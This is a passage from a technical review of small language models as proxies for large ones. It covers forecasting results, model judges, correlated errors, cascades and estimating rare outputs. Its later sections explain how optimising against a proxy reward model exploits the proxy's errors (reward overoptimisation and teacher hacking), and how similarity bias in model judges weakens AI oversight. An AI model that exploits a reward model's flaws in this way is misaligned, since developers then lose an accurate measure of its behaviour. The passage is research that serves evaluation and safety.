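Several research groups have trained small models on questions about events that happened after the models' original training data ended. The model reads relevant news, reasons and states a probability, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, a betting site whose prices serve as the crowd's probabilities. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated training questions from news articles and tested the model partly on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that runs its own web searches.

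The last column shows calibration error, the average difference between groups of similar forecasts and how often their events happened.

| Study | Test questions | Small model | Larger model | Brier score, small and larger | Calibration error, small and larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 14 billion parameters | OpenAI's o1 | 0.190, 0.202 | 0.062, 0.093 |
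| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 293 from Metaculus | 32 billion | Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.179, 0.211 | 0.104, 0.191 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 500 generated from news | 32 billion | Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.198, 0.226 | 0.060, 0.170 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 265 from Polymarket | 35 billion, 3 billion active | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.254, 0.256 | 0.128, higher |

The small model has the lower Brier score in every row, but the comparisons are less impressive than they look. The 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 real questions and about 100,000 machine-written ones, and its score combines seven runs per question. A version trained only on the real questions scored 0.199, about the same as o1. The betting market's score was lower than both, at 0.151.

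The larger model in the second and third rows had no special training in forecasting, and it uses only 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the smaller model's 32 billion. Before its forecasting training, the smaller model scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, so its lead comes from that training. Size still matters among models without such training. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast better than their smaller versions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

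In the last row, both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Afifi and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by dropping any that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. But the market scored 0.189, so the questions were still partly predictable. A near-tie at this level is weak evidence that the small model has the large one's forecasting ability.

When Afifi and colleagues let the models see market prices, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models can copy human forecasts they find in training data or search results. Two models that copy the same price will agree closely, but their agreement isn't evidence of what either would predict without it.

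Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions generated from news, most of which had a person or a place as the answer. On 302 new questions, it beat OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b on a modified Brier score, but several larger models named the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b did significantly better.

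### Equal scores, different forecasts

None of these scores measures whether a small model gives the same forecast as a large one on a particular question. The best evidence on that comes from Mantic, a forecasting company that trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models. Always forecasting 50% would score 0 on this scale, and perfect foresight would score 100. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what happened rose from 65% to 69%.

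Aitchison and colleagues compared the trained model's forecasts with those of four general-purpose models on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. The trained model was about as accurate, but its forecasts differed more from Gemini 3 Pro's than GPT-5's or Kimi K2.5's did.

Averaging the models' forecasts confirmed the difference. Combining GPT-5's forecasts with Gemini 3 Pro's improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, while adding the trained model's forecasts produced a gain of about 2.7 points. Averaging helps only when forecasts differ. The Brier score of the average of two forecasts a and b is lower (better) than the mean of their separate scores by exactly (a − b)²/4. For forecasts of 60% and 80%, the improvement is 0.01 whether or not the event happens.

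The trained model's forecasts are therefore useful in combination with the large models' forecasts but a poor substitute for them. This is consistent with its training, in which the reward depended on actual outcomes rather than on a larger model's predictions. The evidence comes from one tournament, and a 120-billion-parameter model isn't very small. The forecasts of a model with a few billion parameters could be closer to those of the large models or further from them.

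Public rankings also compare accuracy, so a small model's rank doesn't show how closely its forecasts resemble a large model's. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows when the models submit their forecasts. In early 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Both designs prevent models from looking up the outcome.

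### Which events the questions cover

Most forecasting questions are about prominent events, where a small model's knowledge has the fewest gaps. The 2025 Polymarket test excluded questions on which nobody had traded, and Afifi and colleagues required at least $5,000 in trades. Chandak and colleagues note that all the main question sites have too many questions about US politics, and that Polymarket also has too many about cryptocurrency and Metaculus too many about technology. They drew their own questions from news articles and kept only those that another model could answer with a search engine after the event. This removed faulty questions, but probably also questions about events with little online coverage.

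The models also had relevant articles in their prompts when they made forecasts, which reduces the need for stored knowledge. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, retrieved articles raised accuracy by 9% to 18%. In the pruning experiments, models lost their recall of facts before their ability to use the prompt, so a small model should do relatively well when the prompt contains the evidence. Matching a large model on a widely reported election is therefore weak evidence that a small model would match it on a little-reported planning dispute in a small town.

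The data don't clearly show how large this effect is. *Future-as-Label* suggests that wide news coverage may have helped on the Metaculus questions. Yet its small model led the larger one by almost as much on the generated questions (0.028) as on the Metaculus questions (0.032). OpenForecaster did better against gpt-oss-120b on news questions than on Metaculus ones. A direct test would sort questions by how much had been written about their subjects, as Li's tiers do for facts.

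*Not So Fast*, a critique of ForecastBench by the forecasting company Good Judgment, points out that many of the benchmark's questions concern standard data series such as interest rates and temperatures. A model can often forecast these by extending recent figures, so it needs little obscure knowledge.

### Small models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. A small grader can agree closely with a large one when the grading is easy. Chandak and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to grade answers during training and the much larger Llama 4 Scout in the final tests. Both graders had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the answer being graded meant the same thing. They agreed in about 97% of cases.

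Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each judge accepts 20% of answers at random, both accept 4% and both reject 64%, so they agree 68% of the time without sharing any judgement. The usual correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives (0.97 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.91. The agreement is still high, but a raw figure of 97% would mean much less if both judges rejected nearly everything.

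Judging is harder without the correct answer. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges use only their own knowledge to grade 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. They measured how much each judge's scores depended on a model's accuracy and on how similar its answers were to the judge's own.

| Judge | Effect of similarity to the judge | Effect of real accuracy |
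|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.61 | 0.92 |

In both families, accuracy affected the large judge's ratings about twice as much as the small judge's, and similarity affected the large judge's ratings less. Small and large judges should therefore differ most on wrong answers that the small judge would also have given. These are averages over many questions, so they don't show how often two judges agree on a single answer. Similarity still affected large judges' ratings. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rated the 7-billion-parameter Qwen above the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

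*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as judges overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks any answer that matches its own as right. A weaker model gets 60% right, all on questions the judge also gets right. Both miss the same 20% of questions, and if they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 72%. A model that is right 95% of the time can score at most 85%, because the judge rejects its correct answers wherever the judge is mistaken. A small judge is therefore least reliable for comparing models that are better than it is.

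A judge can also err mostly in one direction. Afifi and colleagues needed a model to remove web pages that revealed an event's outcome. On their labelled test cases, Anthropic's Claude Haiku made no mistakes, while four alternatives, including a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, tended to discard valid evidence. Collecting more judgements from the same model wouldn't cancel this bias. Haiku's size is undisclosed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

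### Shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on four-option exam questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, mostly on ten-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

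Agreement was higher for models from the same company, for models of similar size and for accurate models. Kim and colleagues' fitted formula for the first collection predicts that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation above average accuracy, would share roughly 74% of their wrong answers. The figure falls to 58% if one of the models is instead one standard deviation below average, and to 52% if both are. A small model that is much less accurate than the large one should therefore be a worse guide to the large model's mistakes than another large model.

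Models can easily share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong options are far more tempting than others and an error in the answer key marks good models wrong for the same correct answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, as would happen if the answer key were wrong. The answer format also matters. In Li's test of obscure facts, which offered no answer options, the median rate of matching mistakes between different developers' models was zero.

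Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a panel of models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84%. The best single model was right on 91%.

Goel and colleagues developed a similarity measure that uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options. It takes the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one from its own distribution, then corrects for chance agreement as above, using the average probability each model gives the right option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. This makes large models better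 proxies for each other, but it isn't direct evidence about small models as proxies for large ones, because each comparison was between models of similar ability.

The similarity measure is designed to detect shared mistakes, and it can fail to detect that two models are identical. Suppose two identical models each assign 60% probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question. Answers sampled independently from them would match 52% of the time. The measure's baseline for unrelated models is also 52%, so it gives the pair a similarity of zero, even though their KL divergence of zero shows that their predictions are identical.

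Two models' forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions and subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single source. But suppose 30% of events happen and two models issue unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.21 to both errors and each forecast adds 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.25 = 0.84. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't establish that the models share mistakes. Comparing the forecasts directly, as Aitchison and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

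## Using a cheap proxy for averages, single cases, optimisation and rare events

If a small model disagrees with a large one on 5% of cases, how much that matters depends on the use. To estimate the large model's average rating of 100,000 essays, a researcher can correct for the disagreements by having the large model rate a small sample. That correction doesn't show whether a particular essay is among the 5%, which matters to someone who wants the large model's rating of that essay. A search for the highest-rated essay will turn up disagreements at a rate far above 5%, and the models may disagree on every instance of an event that happens once in a thousand cases.

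### Correcting an average with a small sample

Suppose a company can afford to run the large model on only 200 of the 100,000 essays. The small model rates all of them, and the large model rates 200 picked at random. The small model's overall average is 7.1, and on the 200 shared essays its ratings are on average 0.4 higher than the large model's. The corrected estimate is 7.1 − 0.4 = 6.7. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

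estimate = small model's average over all cases + average of (large − small) over the sample

The second term measures the first term's bias, so the estimate has no systematic error, however poor the small model is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for yes-or-no labels at any sample size. But a poor small model makes the estimate noisier. If the two models' ratings have the same spread and a correlation below 0.5, the differences between them vary more than the large model's ratings do, so the company would do better to ignore the small model.

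An older technique, the control variate, avoids that problem by adding a multiplier λ:

estimate = large model's sample average + λ × (small model's overall average − small model's sample average)

The bracket shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually good or bad essays. Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the small model. If the small model has rated a practically unlimited number of essays, the only noise comes from the n sampled ones, and the variance of the estimate is

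(σ_L² − 2λ × Cov(L, S) + λ² × σ_S²) / n

where L and S are the two models' ratings of the same essay. This is lowest when λ = Cov(L, S)/σ_S², which leaves σ_L² × (1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the ratings. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 1 − 0.81 = 19% of what the large model's ratings would give alone. The 200 expensive ratings are then worth about 1,050.

| Correlation | Variance that remains | Value of each large-model rating |
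|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 |

With only ten additional small-model ratings for each large-model rating, the multiple at a correlation of 0.9 is 3.8 instead of 5.3. The company can use the same 200 essays to estimate the correlation, and therefore how much the small model is helping. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) applies control variates to tests of mathematical reasoning, where models can generate any number of extra signals.

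The distribution of the small model's errors matters as well as their average size. Student A from the earlier example trails the large model by exactly 0.1 nats at every position, so a single check is enough to find the whole correction. Student B trails by 5 nats at 2% of positions. Its differences from the large model have a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, so after 200 checks the standard error is still 0.05 nats, half the average gap.

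The sample has to be random and come from the same population as the rest. A correction measured on this year's essays may be wrong for next year's. The correction also applies only to the overall average, so essays on an unusual topic need their own sample.

### When the correction saves little

A proxy can agree with the true labels often and still correlate weakly with them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered a judge that marks another model's answers right or wrong, with a few true labels to correct the judge's bias. They proved that if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, the squared correlation ρ² is at most 0.5. Even unlimited verdicts then make the true labels at most as informative as twice as many labels would be alone, and no other unbiased method that uses the same randomly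 sampled scores can do better.

For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misjudges 100 of the answers, then in the best case the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so each true label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that accepted every answer would also be correct 90% of the time, but it would not help because its verdicts would never vary.

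Dorner and colleagues also calculated how far a judge model could reduce the number of true labels needed for exam questions and chatbot comparisons. The reduction was less than twofold, often much less, except when a leading model judged the much weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. A more accurate judge could allow a larger reduction, up to fourfold if it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model.

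The proof requires only two yes-or-no variables, so it also applies when a small model stands in for a large one. If a large model flags 5% of posts as harmful, a small model that flags nothing agrees with it on 95% of them. Using the small model can cut the number of labels needed from the large one by more than half only if the two agree on more than 95% of posts.

Leaving out the correction can reverse the ranking of two models, which is worse than adding noise to their scores. As the earlier example showed, a model that is right 95% of the time scores at most 85% with a judge that is right 80% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time, including on every question the judge gets right, scores 90% with the same judge and so ranks above the better model. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the better models are right wherever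 the judge is.

### Cascades for single cases

The corrected average doesn't reveal which essays the small model misrated. A cascade tries to identify them. The small model answers every case, and the system passes a case to the large model when the small one's confidence is below a threshold. If the small model costs c_S per case, the large one costs c_L, and the system passes up a share e of the cases, then

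cost per case = c_S + e × c_L

If a small model costs 2% as much to run as the large one and passes 20% of cases on to it, the cascade costs 2% + 20% = 22% as much as using the large model for every case. If the small model's answers differ from the large model's on 3% of the cases it keeps, the cascade differs from the large model on 0.8 × 3% = 2.4% of all cases.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring students' work, using the confidence written in the small model's output. The researchers chose the cheapest threshold that kept the cascade's chance-corrected agreement within 0.02 of the large model's score alone. The last column applies the cost formula to their savings.

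| Model family | Reduction in cost | Reduction in median delay | Largest possible share passed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 76% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT | 49% | 64% | 51% |
| Gemini | 81% | 82% | 19% |

These are large savings, but a cascade that matches the large model's accuracy need not reproduce its individual ratings.

The confidence signal can determine whether a cascade works. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured small models' average entropy over the tokens of their answers on five datasets. This average was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. Averaging may have hidden the useful part of the signal. In the *R2R* measurements, a small model's entropy was 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere, but few of an answer's tokens are divergent.

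*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers. The user picks an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and the method uses questions with known answers to determine how large the sets must be to include the right answer 95% of the time. The small model's answer is used only when its set contains a single option. The same procedure would limit how often the small model's answers differ from the large model's if the large model's answers replaced the known ones.

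The guarantee applies to the average over all questions. If the limit is errors on 5% of all questions and the small model answers 60% of them itself, up to 8.3% of its answers could be wrong, and all of those errors could be on rare cases.

### Confident mistakes and missing facts

A cascade can't catch a mistake that the small model makes confidently. In the earlier forecasting example, student B gave about 0.3% in two cases where the large model gave 90%. A cascade that sent only forecasts near 50% to the large model would keep both errors, because a forecast of 0.3% implies near certainty that the event won't happen. Distillation from only a teacher's top choices can make this worse by leaving students overconfident.

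The evidence that a model's uncertainty gives some warning of its errors comes mostly from reasoning and grading tasks. For facts the model doesn't know, the evidence is indirect and mixed. A cascade could easily send a larger model the obscure questions in Li's test that GPT-5 mini and nano declined to answer, but not so easily those that GPT-4.1 answered wrongly. Even when a model answers wrongly, its probabilities might show uncertainty that its reply doesn't.

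Whether the question asks for the missing fact directly probably also matters. A small model that never learned a town's founding year should spread its probability over many years when asked for it, which gives high entropy. But if a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the small model never learned about a rare interaction between them, it answers "safe" with high confidence, because most pairs are safe and the question doesn't mention the interaction.

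In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), several small models answer, and the system calls the large model when their answers differ in meaning. This should work well for founding years, because separately trained models rarely make the same wrong guess about an obscure fact. It would fail for the medicines, where all the small models would give the same reasonable default.

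A user can measure the small model's confident mistakes by sending the large model a random sample of the cases the small model would have kept. If 200 such checks find no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement among those cases is probably below 1.5%. An error rate near that limit may be acceptable for grading essays but far too high for checking prescriptions.

### Why search finds the disagreements

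Developers often use a small model's ratings to choose among many candidates or to train another model to get higher ratings. The simplest version is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. The small model's rating equals the large model's rating plus an error, so selecting for high ratings also selects for positive errors.

If the error is ordinary bell-curve noise, it does limited damage. When the two models' ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the answer the small model rates highest out of 1,000 appears to be 3.6 standard deviations above average on the large model's scale, but is really 2.9 above. The small model's rating exaggerates the improvement, but searching through more answers still finds better ones.

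Rare, large errors are far worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that earns it the proxy's top rating, although the large model would rate it as average. The table shows what happens as n, the number of answers sampled, grows, with the same noise as before on all other answers. KL is the divergence of the selected answers from ordinary ones, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n sampling.

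| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | Chance that the winner has the quirk | Winner's average rating by the large model (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

The quirk has almost no effect on the average error, and a random check of a few hundred answers would probably miss it. But a search over 10,000 answers will almost certainly find and choose it, so a proxy that is adequate for averages can be useless for optimisation.

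### How the size of the proxy changes the limit

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall using reward models from the GPT-3 era. Reward models rate answers so that developers can train assistants to give better ones. A fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its preferences from 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers then optimised against the small models, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's ratings.

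The gold rating first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold rating = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold rating = d × (α − β × ln d)

α reflects how quickly optimisation pays off at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat up the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of a search over 60,000.

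In the best-of-n formula, the gold rating peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With made-up values of 0.8 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak is 0.8 and comes after a search over about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the peak to 1.6, which then comes after a search over roughly 24 million answers. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, approximately with the logarithm of parameter count. Larger proxies therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold rating started to fall, and led to better answers.

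Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Optimising a 6-billion-parameter model produced a smaller gain than optimising a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model started from a higher level, but the gold rating peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, the proxy may learn to reward length if longer answers are usually better in that data. Optimisation then produces answers so long that length no longer helps. Ordinary noise mostly lowers α instead.

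### Newer tests with a larger gold model

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of gold-model comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold rating that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

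Their theory predicts that the gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the search is allowed. A search can reliably pick out only as many good answers as the comparisons give it information about, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve rises only as the square root of log m. In the simplest form of the formula, 500 times more comparisons raise the gain by about 40%. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak ratings. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M in place of its square root did about as well.

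The result gives a rule for how hard to optimise: K should grow in step with log M. A narrower search leaves some of the proxy's information unused, and a wider one risks exploiting its errors. The measured peaks are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the gold ratings to find the best stopping point. A user could do the same only by collecting ratings from the large model along the way.

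Those ratings could also improve the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds and training a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. Under their assumptions, this would add β × d × ln k to the final gold rating, but they didn't test this prediction. The new comparisons would cover the answers that optimisation had started to favour, which is where the old proxy was failing.

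### Teacher hacking

Distillation is also a kind of optimisation, because training minimises the student's distance from the teacher. If the teacher is an imperfect guide to the truth, the student might get closer to the teacher by copying its flaws. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training that moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the truth.

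To measure this, they treated one model, the oracle, as the truth. The teacher learned from text the oracle wrote, and the student learned from the teacher. When the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries of news articles for up to 50 passes, its KL divergence from the teacher kept falling, but its divergence from the oracle fell at first and then rose.

The effect disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries throughout training, and it did not appear in the first one to three passes over the fixed set. It was stronger when the set covered fewer articles with more summaries of each. The cause therefore seems to be repeated training on narrow data. A student can move away from the oracle and still be a good proxy for the teacher.

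A related problem with on-policy distillation is that the teacher's grades can favour the wrong answer. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the likelihoods that teachers gave to right and wrong solutions of the same problem. On some tasks, the wrong solution got the higher likelihood more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced this share by only a few percentage points. This could help explain why students in Bao and colleagues' experiments sometimes got worse at mathematics while their reward from the teacher kept rising.

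### Rare events in a sample of 200

A sample of 200 cases has an 82% chance of containing no instances of a one-in-a-thousand event, in which case it can't show how the small model handles such events. If it contains one, the estimated rate is one in 200, five times too high. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 20% of its value takes about 25 instances, so the large model would have to check about 25,000 cases. Running the small model on more cases doesn't help if it misses the events.

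The problem is much milder if the large model gives a probability. If it gives each of 200 events about a 0.1% chance, the 200 answers are enough to estimate the average well, and comparing any one of them with a small model's 0.01% reveals the small model's error. For a one-word answer, the user can read the probability from the large model's output. Sampling still fails when a few unknown cases account for nearly all of the risk.

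A small model can help to find those cases, but only the ones it recognises. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are dangerous, and the small model flags 1,000 messages, including 80 of the dangerous ones. The large model can find those 80 in 1,000 runs by checking every flagged message. The other 20 are among the 99,000 unflagged messages, about one in 5,000, so finding even one by random checks would take thousands of runs.

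### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output without running it often enough to see that output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of random English words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They measured these rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times, while each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

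Importance sampling, one of the two approaches, looks for inputs that trigger the output, samples them more often than usual and then corrects for the oversampling. If the output appears only when the input contains a word with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the method might include that word in half of its samples and count each success as 1/500,000. Averaging over all samples then gives the correct rate of one in a million.

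The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the output. The main version splits each set of values into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the parts vary independently.

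Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. But many raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those rates in real use. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs because none of its sampled inputs triggers them, while the recombination method tends to overestimate.

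Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare output into a chain of more common events. A one-in-a-million output could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. At each step, the algorithm keeps the internal states closest to producing the output, generates variations on them and measures how many reach the next step. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

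When underestimates are penalised much more heavily than overestimates, the recombination method could do better because it erred towards overestimates. On the scale Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. A hospital checking for a dangerous failure might well want that asymmetry, but a team with limited time to investigate false alarms might not.

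*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the probability that each test query leads to a harmful response, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extends the curve to the much larger number of queries that a released model will receive. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the trend continued, the riskiest of a million would have a one-in-a-hundred chance.

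The forecast is reliable only if the test queries resemble real ones and the sample extends far enough into the tail for the curve to hold. The paper leaves uncertainty estimates to future work. It also warns against relying on a deliberate search for harmful responses, because it can find cases too rare to occur in use and miss others that will occur.

All of these methods need many runs of the model being studied, and those of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu also need its internal values or gradients. The runs take a lot of compute for a very large model, and outsiders can't get internal values from a closed one. Searching with a small model and testing the results on the large one would take less compute, and each confirmed case would be evidence about the large model. But the search would also turn up quirks of the small model, and it could miss any behaviour that depends on something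 only the large model has learned.
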